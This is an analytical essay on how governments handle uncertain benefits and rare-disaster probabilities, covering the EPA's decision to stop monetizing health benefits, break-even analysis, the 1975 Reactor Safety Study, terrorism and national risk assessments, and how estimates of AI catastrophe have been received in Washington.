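Economists derive the value of a statistical life from what people pay to avoid small risks. If people on average pay $10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value is $10 multiplied by 100,000, or $1m. For smaller rules, the EPA did not run the air-quality model and instead multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by an average health benefit per ton.

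In its analysis of the final turbine rule, EPA (2026) argues that these methods gave the public "a false sense of precision". It lists uncertainties about how pollution affects health, how to value deaths and which discount rate to use. It especially criticizes the benefit-per-ton method, which does not account for where the pollution occurs. The agency also objects to having published point estimates. It says it will keep quantifying emissions and will resume monetizing health effects once it has enough confidence in its models.

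The analysis still puts a dollar value on the effects on companies. The EPA estimates that the rule will save them between $34m and $87m at a 3 percent discount rate. Its yearly projections for nitrogen oxides, which help form fine particles and ozone, add up to between 765 tons less and 220 tons more from 2027 to 2032 than without the rule. The analysis therefore shows that companies will save money, but not whether the air will get cleaner or dirtier over those years or how either outcome would affect people's health.

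#### The agency's reply

In *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, an EPA spokesperson told Axios that not monetizing the health impact "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" it. The agency also noted that some rules under President Biden lacked monetized benefits. The spokesperson's point is correct in general. In the school lunch and prison rules, for example, officials valued something they had not priced.

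This argument is less convincing for the turbine rule, because the EPA also stopped estimating how many deaths and illnesses the rule would prevent, and now describes those effects only in words. Someone who objects to pricing lives, or who thinks $12m is far too high, could still publish the number of deaths prevented. The agency still counts tons of emissions, but Robinson points out that you can tell almost nothing about health from emissions alone, since the harm depends on who breathes the pollution.

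EPA head Lee Zeldin said in January 2026 that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits. Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul*, a strongly critical opinion piece from August 2026, argues that later rules have proved him wrong. It says the EPA has since left health benefits out of its repeal of one vehicle rule, its delay of another, and its rules on power plants and wood products. Milford adds rules on waste incinerators and on plants that sterilize equipment with ethylene oxide, which causes cancer. The EPA may still have considered these benefits, but it has given outsiders no way to check.

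#### The rebuttal and the sympathetic critic

Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* responds to the agency point by point. The think tank says the EPA had long reported uncertainty. The EPA's software routinely produced a range of likely values for the health effects and their monetary worth, and the agency published separate results from different health studies when it could not tell which was more accurate. OMB and EPA guidance both call for a central estimate and a range.

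The rebuttal also finds that the EPA applies its standard only to benefits. Cost estimates are uncertain too, partly because companies find cheaper ways to comply, but the EPA covers this in a few lines of the turbine analysis and publishes the costs anyway. This is the rebuttal's strongest point, because an agency that distrusted all uncertain figures would have left out both costs and benefits or given ranges for both.

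The EPA has a point about how it used to present its figures. When it tightened the national standard for fine particles in 2024, it announced in a press release that the change would bring up to 4,500 fewer premature deaths and up to $46bn in net benefits in 2032. Its analysis also included a lower estimate of $22bn in net benefits, which the press release left out. The obvious remedy would have been to announce the range.

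Dudley, who also helped write the guide for readers of regulatory analyses, shares more of the EPA's doubts than Resources for the Future does. She thinks the agency's assumptions tended to exaggerate the benefits, and finds it hard to believe that reducing one pollutant is worth as much as all other federal rules combined, including those on food, transport, workplaces and drinking water. She objects to the benefit-per-ton method and to treating all fine particles as equally harmful, whether they are toxic or ordinary dust. She also thinks that using a single value for every death overstates the benefits of preventing deaths among the elderly, because society would pay more to give an 8-year-old a full life than to give an 80-year-old one more year.

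They also disagree about the harm from low levels of pollution. Dudley doubts the estimates of deaths at pollution levels below those researchers have studied, and below the national standard. Resources for the Future replies that the standard is a policy choice and does not mark a level below which pollution is harmless. Milford reports that recent studies of very large groups found deaths rising with pollution even at low levels, with no apparent threshold. These findings make it hard to defend a value of zero below the standard, though exactly how fast deaths rise with pollution there is less certain.

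Dudley nonetheless concludes that the solution "cannot be to remove those benefits from the scale altogether". She recommends most-likely estimates, reasonable ranges and more research. Her opposition to the EPA's decision is more persuasive because she accepts much of the criticism behind it.

#### What the change may affect

Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told Axios that the agency had mostly used monetized benefits to win support for its rules and had not really based decisions on them. He did not expect the change to affect any outcomes, though he said it might remove an argument opponents could use against the agency.

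Bryan Hubbell, who worked at the EPA for 27 years and is now at Resources for the Future, agrees that the change does not directly affect the legality of national air standards. But he says the estimates helped the agency set the broader direction of its policies, and that it will now be harder to tell the public what a standard achieves.

Both men have a stake in this, because Holmstead practices at the law firm Bracewell and Hubbell is defending methods his former agency used for decades. They could both be right, since the figures may have had little effect on individual limits but more on which pollutants the agency worked on.

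Courts may also influence whether agencies can leave effects without a dollar value. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) lists limiting rules to those with net benefits among the aims of Clinton's order, but nobody can sue under that order. In comments to NPR posted by Bracewell (2026), Holmstead said that agencies have to consider both costs and benefits but that courts have not settled how. The 2008 decision on truck standards is the obvious precedent for challengers, because the agency in that case had also cited a wide range of estimates.

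Outsiders have begun to publish their own figures. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing standards for vehicles and power plants will cost about $780bn in lost health benefits, on top of the climate damage. Such estimates keep the effect in the debate, but they come from people who have already criticized the agency, and officials can dismiss them more easily than a figure in their own analysis.

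### Budgets that count only costs

Putting a dollar value on a benefit achieves little if a policy counts only costs. In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which tells agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one and limits the total cost of new rules after subtracting the savings from repeals. It expanded his first-term Executive Order 13771, which required two repeals for each new rule. The Regulatory Review notes that neither the cost budget nor the repeal requirement in the earlier order took benefits into account.

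Suppose an agency has two rules. One costs $100m a year and prevents $1bn of harm, while the other costs $40m and prevents $30m. Under a cost-benefit test, the agency would keep the first rule and repeal the second. But if it needs to save $100m to make room for a new rule, only repealing the first would save enough. The calculation leaves out the $1bn of harm that rule prevents, however carefully economists estimated it.

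Under the first-term order, the White House told agencies that the older cost-benefit requirement still applied, so in principle the budget was an extra test. But the two tests can lead to opposite decisions. In 2018, researchers at Resources for the Future examined rules the administration was considering repealing. For some, including a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas sites, repeal looked worthwhile if they counted only the industry's savings, but was a net loss to society if they also counted the lost benefits.

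The EPA's new approach makes conflicts between the cost-benefit table and the budget harder to see. If the agency puts a dollar value only on costs, the table contains the same information as the budget, and repealing a rule looks like a saving in both.

### Break-even analysis

An agency that cannot estimate a rule's benefit can use break-even analysis to work out how large the benefit would have to be to cover the rule's cost. The analysis requires only the cost and a unit for measuring the benefit.

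The 2024 standard for fine particles is an easy case. The EPA expected it to cost about $590m in 2032 and to prevent at least 2,000 deaths that year, which is at most about $295,000 per death prevented. Very few officials would think that too much, even if they reject the usual value of $12m per death prevented. The benefits would still exceed the cost if the EPA had overestimated the deaths prevented by a factor of ten and the right value were $3m.

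The EPA could have done something similar for the gas turbines. Part of the rule loosens the limit for large, efficient models, which saves fuel but produces more nitrogen oxides. In the lower of the agency's two scenarios, the fuel savings, less the higher cost of the turbines, are worth $53m at a discount rate of 3 percent. Each year's new turbines add 47 tons of pollution a year. If they keep polluting at that rate for the 30 years over which the EPA counted their fuel savings, the looser limit is worthwhile as long as an extra ton does less than about $11,000 of harm, also discounted at 3 percent. The benefit-per-ton values that the agency stopped using were meant for this kind of comparison. Even an imprecise value might have shown whether the harm is above or below $11,000 a ton.

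For a rare disaster, the missing number is usually a probability. Suppose a rule costs $100m a year and might prevent a disaster that would cost $50bn. The rule covers its cost if

reduction in yearly probability × $50bn = $100m,

so the reduction has to be at least 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. A fall from 1 percent a year to 0.8 percent would be just enough. American agencies have used this method for rules against terrorism, where they also lack a credible probability.

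The answer depends heavily on the assumed size of the disaster.

| Loss if the disaster happens | Cut in yearly probability needed to justify $100m a year | Equivalent to preventing one disaster every |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 1 percentage point | 100 years |
| $50bn | 0.2 percentage points | 500 years |
| $1,000bn | 0.01 percentage points | 10,000 years |

Break-even analysis does not show whether the rule would achieve the required cut in risk. If the yearly probability of the $50bn disaster is 0.1 percent, the rule cannot cover its cost even if it removes the risk completely. At 1 percent it has to remove a fifth of the risk, and at 10 percent only a fiftieth. Officials therefore still need a rough idea of the probability, which they lacked in the first place. They can do without it only if the required cut is so large that no rule could achieve it, or so small that almost any rule would.

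The second possibility is easy to abuse. Someone who wants a rule can assume a larger disaster until the required cut in risk looks trivial, and nobody can measure a change of 0.01 percentage points to prove them wrong. Opponents can assume a smaller disaster to make the required cut look large. The calculation also assumes that the government is risk-neutral. A government willing to pay extra to avoid ruin would accept a smaller cut.

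Agencies can also go wrong by doing the calculation one rule at a time. Suppose the yearly probability of the $50bn disaster is 0.5 percent, and five agencies each propose a $100m rule against it. Each agency may think it reasonable to expect its rule to cut the probability by 0.2 percentage points. But for all five rules to break even, they would have to cut it by one percentage point in total, which is twice the original probability.

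Masur and Posner's proposal would help with this. They want officials to go beyond the break-even figure and guess the missing number from what the agency's staff know. Agencies would have to publish the guess, revise it using evidence collected after the rule takes effect, and use the same estimates as other agencies. If five agencies shared one estimate of the disaster's probability, they would notice that the reductions they claimed added up to more than the total risk.

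Sinden instead concludes from the missing data that agencies can rarely carry out the formal cost-benefit analysis that the guidance calls for. She thinks this strengthens the case for setting limits in other ways, such as by what technology can achieve or what protects health. Her approach avoids guessing at benefits, though someone still has to decide how much expense is feasible. Masur and Posner's approach works best when evidence arrives after the rule takes effect, as it would for school lunches. For a disaster that happens once in 500 years, officials might wait decades and learn almost nothing about whether their guess was right.

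## Models of rare disasters in government

Officials can use break-even analysis to work out how far a rule must cut the yearly probability of a disaster, but they still need some idea of that probability. If the disaster has seldom or never happened, they have to get it from a model or experts. Governments have tried this for nuclear accidents, terrorist attacks and national emergencies, and some of the estimates are old enough that we can see what officials eventually did with them.

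### When there is little to count

CBO could estimate the cost of chemical spills because dozens happen every year. Analysts of rare disasters have to look further back in the historical record or build an estimate from smaller parts.

For natural hazards, modelers can use geology. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report for the Department of Homeland Security, puts the chance of a volcanic supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000 a year, or about one every 15,000 years. Geologists have identified only 47 of these eruptions, most of them from the past 50 million years, so a simple count gives about one every million years. The published rate is some 70 times higher, presumably because it allows for eruptions whose traces have eroded or lie buried. So even for a hazard with a physical record, the estimate depends heavily on a judgment about missing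 data.

Checking such an estimate against experience also takes a very long time. Suppose a model puts the chance of a reactor core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and the true chance is ten times higher. The chance of seeing no melt in 500 reactor-years is 97.5 percent if the model is right and 78 percent if the higher figure is right. A record of 500 reactor-years without a melt is therefore only weak evidence for the model, favoring it by 1.25 to 1.

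Rare, extreme events make this worse. In the three-row hazard example, the row with the least data accounted for 85 percent of the expected loss. A model can be accurate about ordinary years for decades and still be wrong by a factor of ten about that row.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the study. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the commission's regulatory role, published the final version as WASH-1400 in October 1975. Congress extended the act that December, but the timing alone doesn't show that the study persuaded anyone.

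No American power reactor had killed members of the public, so Rasmussen's team estimated the probability of a disaster from the probabilities of more common failures. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the parts or human errors that could cause it. Analysts estimate the probability of each step and multiply these probabilities along the branches.

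NRC staff used the study in this way when they examined a loss of coolant followed by a loss of outside power. They put the chance of the first at about 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of the second within the next hour at about 1 in 50,000. Multiplying these gives 1 in 50 million per reactor-year. But if an earthquake strong enough to break the pipe and cut the power struck once in a million years, that alone would make the combined failure 50 times as likely as the multiplication suggests. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is easy to miss.

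#### From the model to the press release

The NRC said in its press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. It put the chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion each year. At that rate, a million people living near plants would suffer one death every 5,000 years on average. This average doesn't show that almost all the deaths would come from a few very bad accidents.

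According to an NRC meeting record, the EPA wanted the NRC to tightly control how its staff used the study and to quickly document any misuse by the public. But people widely quoted the executive summary as evidence that reactors were extremely safe, according to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979), which cites an article by Rasmussen himself as an example. A page introducing the Union of Concerned Scientists' critical review, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), claims that the government treated the study as definitive proof of safety. That is an opponent's description, though the press release was confident.

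#### The Lewis review and the withdrawal

Morris Udall, who chaired the House interior committee, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, particularly over the executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978.

The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that their error ranges were "greatly understated" because of thin data, common-cause failures that nobody could quantify, and some doubtful statistics. It also found that Rasmussen's staff had evaded or ignored some good criticisms of the draft, and that the text was so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning. Lewis told the commissioners that the executive summary was not a summary. He thought it was meant as a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should never have been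 attached to the report.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement accepting these findings (Hendrie 1979). The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. It did not replace the estimate with a higher or lower one.

In the same statement, the NRC supported wider use of the method, known as probabilistic risk assessment. Lewis's group had called event trees and fault trees the best available tool where the data were adequate. The NRC's instructions to its staff kept the two judgments apart:

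- Staff could use the techniques to compare accident sequences or alternative designs.
- They could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision.
- Anyone comparing nuclear risk with other risks had to mention the wide uncertainty.
- Copies of the study could go out only with the Lewis report and the new statement attached.

News coverage mostly lost this distinction. Science News used the blunter version in its headline, *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979). On television, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* said the government had called "some of the reassurance it had been peddling" unfounded. According to a catalogue entry from NRC (2024), the regulator told one letter writer that it had not withdrawn support for the study but had accepted the Lewis report. So the public heard first that the study proved reactors safe and then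 that it was worthless, though the reviewers held neither view.

#### How the staff had used it

Before the withdrawal, the NRC surveyed its offices on how they had used the study. Lewis (1979), a staff lawyer and not the physicist Lewis, sent the results to the parties in a licensing case.

| Use of the study | Items |
|---|---|
| Relied on its absolute risk figures for a licensing decision | 2 |
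| Used the figures only to compare risks | 9 |
| Used it to illustrate or confirm a staff conclusion, or to help choose between requirements | About 88 |
| Used its figures after adjusting them for other data | 12 |
| Used its method without its figures | 47 |
| Other | 8 |

According to the survey, officials mostly quoted the study's famous number to support views they had reached by other means. The survey may understate the study's influence, because staff answered after the Lewis group had criticized the study and had little reason to say they had relied on it. The official who summarized the results conceded that nobody could tell from the record how much the study had influenced the staff's views.

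One of the 88 shows how a figure used to confirm a judgment can matter. A consultant worried that a reactor might lose both of its backup battery supplies at once. In 1977 the staff estimated that the probability of a shared cause disabling both and melting the core was below 5 in 10 million. The study put the probability of a core melt of any kind at 5 in 100,000, so the staff considered the contribution negligible and told the NRC's advisory committee that the public was adequately protected. The Lewis review later cast doubt on both the total and the handling of shared causes, and the survey listed this as one of only three items that needed another look.

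#### The return of the method

Ten weeks after the withdrawal, about half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. American commercial plants had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then, so one melt was roughly nine or ten times as probable if the true melt rate was ten times the study's estimate. The accident was therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low. It provided little evidence about the study's estimates of deaths, because the plant released little radiation.

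The accident also increased support for risk assessment. The main feedwater pumps failed in the non-nuclear part of the plant, then a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape from the reactor, and the operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. Official investigators then urged the NRC to make more use of risk assessment. The comparison with everyday dangers had failed as a claim about how safe plants already were, but in 1986 the NRC used it to set a safety goal. Under this goal, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people living nearby should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents.

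In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more risk assessment in all regulatory matters, to complement its traditional engineering rules and safety margins. The method has since spread well beyond reactors. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI systems.

### Terrorism

Terrorists choose their targets and respond to defenses, so the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to future risk, even where records exist. A decade with few attacks could mean that the threat is small or that security works, and officials cannot tell which from the attack record alone.

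#### Break-even analysis at the border

In the late 2000s, the Department of Homeland Security required travelers from Canada and Mexico to show a passport or similar document at land crossings. Two RAND researchers, Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette, published a break-even analysis of the requirement in 2008. They took the expected yearly loss from terrorism, $2.7bn to $5.2bn, from a commercial model built for insurers. Using that estimate, they found that the rule had to reduce terrorism losses by 7 to 13 percent to cover its cost. It had to reduce them by 14 to 26 percent if the true risk was half the model's estimate, and by about 3.5 to 6.6 percent if the risk was twice the estimate.

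Showing all three results was good practice, since there were hardly any attacks to test the insurers' model against. But an official who read "7 percent" still had to guess whether checking passports would achieve it, and nobody could measure that. Congress had already ordered the new document requirement in 2004, so the analysis could at most affect how the department carried it out.

The best-known critics of this kind of spending are the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they applied the break-even calculation to the whole increase in homeland security spending since 2001. They found that the increase would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day, to be worth the money. They accused officials of focusing on worst cases and neglecting how unlikely those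 were.

Mueller and Stewart made a useful correction by adding up the spending, but their figure depends on the size of the attack, just as the department's figures do. They assume an attack like the one in Times Square, which was a crude car bomb. A supporter of the spending could assume a nuclear weapon instead and conclude that stopping one attack every few decades would be enough. Mueller and Stewart would answer that a nuclear attack is extremely unlikely, and the argument would then depend again on the missing probability.

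In 2010, a National Research Council committee reported that the Department of Homeland Security did not yet have risk analysis methods adequate to support its decisions, except in its work on natural disasters.

#### Asking insurers about a bomb in Atlanta

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the U.S. government shares insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The program made no payments in its first two decades, so the Treasury has no past claims from which to estimate what it might owe. It instead sends insurers a "data call" with questions about a hypothetical attack, which they can answer without estimating how likely the attack is.

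*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 scenario for which insurers must estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. A car bomb with 100 pounds of explosive goes off at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday at a named street corner in Atlanta and scatters radioactive cesium. The wind carries the cesium about 10 kilometers northeast, across a quarter-circle of some 80 square kilometers. For the workers, insurers may assume medical costs for every employee in the area.

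An insurer can estimate its losses from the Treasury's bomb scenario fairly well, because it knows which buildings and employers it covers in the scenario's 80 square kilometers, and the Treasury has fixed the weather and the size of the bomb. The estimates show how large a loss could be and who would bear it, but not how much to spend on preventing it. The same bomb on a calm day, or in Manhattan, would give a different total.

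The request has become routine. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, calls for the government to make a similar request for severe AI risks.

### The British risk register

The British government has published a National Risk Register since 2008, based on a classified assessment. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", a severe version they still consider plausible. They score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and plot it on a grid, so ministers and local emergency planners can see dozens of very different risks on one page.

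The reasonable worst case can become what people prepare for. The 2017 register listed pandemic influenza with 20,000 to 750,000 deaths, and a new infectious disease with several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. COVID-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Officials had considered a disaster of about this size, but as an influenza pandemic. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

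In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021), the House of Lords' committee on risk planning argued that ranking risks by likelihood led the government to neglect improbable but extreme ones. It also criticized the system's secrecy and short time horizons, and wanted the government to give more attention to what makes the country vulnerable, whatever the cause of a disaster.

The 2023 register disclosed much more of the classified assessment and scored accidents and natural hazards over five years. But the government still plotted risks on a grid of likelihood and impact, which is least informative about the rarest and most severe disasters. The top impact score starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so an accident that kills 1,500 people can get the same score as a pandemic that kills 500,000. The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2 percent, whether the chance is 1 in 600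 or 1 in a million. Two risks in the same cell could therefore differ in expected deaths by a factor of several hundred thousand.

That does less harm if planners use the grid to check that every risk has someone responsible for it, but it would be a serious fault if they used the grid to divide up money. The 2023 register did not place AI on the grid and described it as a "chronic" risk, one that builds up over time. The government published a separate analysis of chronic risks in 2025.

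### The American assessment of global catastrophes

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress asked for numbers. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires "expert estimates" of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from RAND. It was due in December 2023 but came out in late October 2024, about ten months late (AEI, 2024).

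The summary's entries on likelihood take very different forms.

| Hazard | Likelihood in the summary |
|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3,000 meters wide | Every 10 million years or so |
| Supereruption | Every 15,000 years or so |
| Warming above 4°C | Less than 1 percent |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80 percent |
| Severe pandemic | No figure |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain"; no figure |

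Willis and colleagues did not focus mainly on probabilities because, for new or poorly understood risks, they would have little confidence in an estimate from any source, including structured surveys of experts. They also thought that ranking such different hazards by probability would hide more information than it revealed. Instead, they asked the same questions about every hazard: how it could unfold, what damage it could do, how good the evidence is and what could reduce the risk. Their grid shows the geographic extent of the damage on one axis and the quality of the evidence on the other, where the British grid shows likelihood.

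Willis and LaTourrette, who both worked on the assessment, had used a probability model for the border rule, so the lack of an estimate for AI hardly reflects a general dislike of numbers. Congress still did not get part of what it had asked for. An "expert estimate" can be a judgment, and the summary reports other people's estimates for nuclear war even though they disagree almost completely. The researchers could have given a similar range for AI. A range that wide might not have helped anyone choose a policy, but it would have shown legislators how far experts disagree.

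The assessment is hard to interpret even though it leaves out the number. Willis and colleagues write that uncertainty makes it difficult to determine how AI risk will change over the next decade, but they list it as increasing in a table. They also judge the evidence inadequate to conclude that AI's effects on other hazards would lead to a global catastrophe in that period. Supporters of AI regulation can quote the table, and opponents can quote the judgment about evidence.

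The researchers still list options for reducing AI risk, including testing and oversight after release, the ability to roll systems back, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. They recommend research to reduce the uncertainty, and detailed plans once the evidence is adequate. Waiting for evidence makes sense for supervolcanoes, which will not change much while people study them, but it is riskier for AI, which changes faster than researchers can gather evidence, especially as the law requires a new assessment only every ten years.

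### Which outputs lasted

The only result that a government clearly disowned was the Reactor Safety Study's overall risk figure, along with the summary that promoted it. A letter to the NRC from Udall, a powerful congressman, prompted the review that discredited the figure before the accident at Three Mile Island. Without the letter, the figure might well have stood until then.

Comparisons within the same study held up better than its totals because an error that affects two options equally does not change their ranking. If an analyst's risk estimates for two valve designs are both ten times too low, the safer design still ranks as safer, but their contribution to the total is also ten times too low. The ranking can be wrong when the error affects one design more than the other, as a common cause of failure might.

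The Treasury's loss estimates avoid the problem by assuming that the attack has happened, and break-even figures avoid it by leaving the probability to the reader. The British grid does give probabilities, but in wide bands that officials revise in each edition, so they can correct a bad entry without disowning the whole register. RAND's researchers gave no figure for AI in their summary, so there was none to withdraw later.

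The model outputs that have stayed in use are least helpful to officials who must decide whether a danger is acceptable in total, or how much to spend on it. These officials need an absolute probability, and the NRC's experience suggests that they can use one if they treat it as uncertain and also rely on other safeguards. The NRC took about twenty years to settle on that policy, after one discredited summary and a partial meltdown.

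## How estimates of AI catastrophe have been received so far

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published an estimate of reactor risk, which it later withdrew, but officials who want a similar number for AI catastrophe have to get it from academic economists or from people who work on the technology. The summary of RAND's assessment for Congress gives no likelihood for such a catastrophe, and the Congressional Budget Office has studied AI's effects on growth and the budget rather than disasters.

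Officials seem to have taken little notice of the several AI catastrophe models, which are formal models or structured estimates of the probability, cost or acceptable level of a disaster caused by AI. The numbers politicians repeat in public are mostly personal judgments, and it is hard to tell how much even those have mattered.

### The estimates on offer

Some models weigh the growth AI might bring against the chance that it kills everyone. In 2024 the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth of 10 percent a year. As Thompson (2026) summarizes the result in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the growth is worth the risk only if people expect AI to lengthen their lives a great deal, or if extra income stays valuable to them even when they are very rich. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s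 Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI's development as given and finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on making it safer, roughly $300bn for the United States, is worthwhile in most scenarios, even if the government cares only about people alive today. An official could quote Jones's 2024 paper in favor of speed and his 2025 paper in favor of caution, although they address different questions and do not conflict.

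A successor paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, November 2026), models a regulator who promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below about 1 percent and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. In the main scenario, safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. That takes at least 17 months even with all of a company's computing power, and the regulator has 30 months. An official would probably remember that the policy cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. But Gan takes the 75 percent as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. If safety research turns out to be less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises.

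Other researchers start from scenarios. *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, proposes a process that officials could commission, but doesn't give them a figure to quote. One team would invent detailed AI disasters, and insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. If a scenario had a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and an average loss of $400bn, it would add $2bn a year to the expected loss. The total would leave out disasters nobody has imagined, so the researchers want the teams to repeat the exercise and gradually shrink that gap.

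Individuals have also stated probabilities, usually without explaining how they reached them. The Indian Express quotes Evan Hubinger, and *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alex Turner and Jacob Coxon. The figures from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano come from a Senate speech reproduced in NDTV Profit’s *‘AI Is A National Emergency’*.

| Person | Figure | Event | Period or condition |
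|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction | A few decades |
| Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | About 1 in 3 | AI takeover | Not stated |
| Coxon, formerly Anthropic | "More likely than not" | Humanity loses control | "On the current path" |
| Christiano, OpenAI board | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | If AI stays on its fastest path |

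These five estimates cover different events and periods, so an official can't sensibly average them or treat the spread between them as a range. People might survive a loss of control, for example, and Christiano's figure applies only to the fastest path.

### How much depends on the probability

Jones also has to assume a probability of catastrophe. His baseline is 1 percent, which is cautious compared with the median answer of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers. American agencies value a life at about $10m, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones then assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 percent of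 GDP every year for ten years.

The table shows how the answer changes when only the probability changes. Jones reports the results for 0.5 and 1 percent, and the other two come from putting different probabilities into his formula.

| Risk of extinction with no spending | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | Nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 10% | About 40% |

An official who thinks the risk is 0.2 percent would conclude from this model that the government should spend nothing, while one who accepts Hubinger's figure would conclude that it should spend about the same share of GDP as the United States spent on its military at the height of the Second World War. Jones's simulations sample probabilities between 0 and 2 percent, so they do not cover Hubinger's figure. The answer "at least 1 percent of GDP" applies mainly to people who already believe the risk is in that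 range.

The benefit of the spending is just as uncertain. Jones finds that spending can be unjustified when the risk is low and the spending is ineffective, and Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

Jones also makes a comparison that would be easier to use in a speech. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar effort might be reasonable. He concedes there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

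### The scenario the White House called science fiction

The White House gave one of its more substantive replies to a scenario about job losses rather than extinction. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a paper describing a 2028 in which AI has made the economy far more productive but much human labor unnecessary. Unemployment rises, consumers stop spending and share prices fall. The Nasdaq fell by more than 1 percent the following Monday, a drop that Niquette and Shirley (2026) attribute to the paper. The index recovered the next day.

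Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the paper "an interesting piece of science fiction" and objected that it violates basic accounting. He argued that if AI raises production, it also raises income and spending, because somebody receives the money from whatever is sold. He added that if AI disappoints, there is no productivity boom to destroy the jobs.

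This is a fair objection to the claim that total income collapses, because output has grown. It is weaker against the claim that workers lose out, since total income can rise while most of the gains go to people who own the machines. Dynan and colleagues' fourth fiscal scenario combines faster growth with fewer workers and gains for wealthy owners of capital.

Yared disputed whether the scenario made sense, and in the reported remarks he did not discuss how likely it was. He also said the administration's position on AI was "to lean into it", so he had a policy to defend as well as an economic argument. Still, he gave a reason that other economists can check.

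### September in Washington

In the second week of September 2026, Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, publicly agreed and gave his own estimate of more than 10 percent.

Members of both parties called for action. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked the Speaker of the House to convene a special session on AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks".

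The Trump administration dismissed the warnings. When a reporter asked President Trump on September 10 whether he was concerned about AI leading to human extinction, he said he was not, and that he worried about the United States failing to "win AI" against China. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the warnings as little more than fear of data centers and change. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called Coxon's warnings a media operation "designed to scare the public".

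Trump responded to Hubinger's estimate by pointing to a different danger, without giving a number for it, and Sacks questioned the motives behind the warnings. Nobody in these remarks argued that the probability was 1 percent or that Hubinger had reasoned badly. A personal estimate is easy to dismiss this way because it comes with no calculation for critics to answer. A formal model would at least give them something specific to attack, as the Citrini paper did for Yared.

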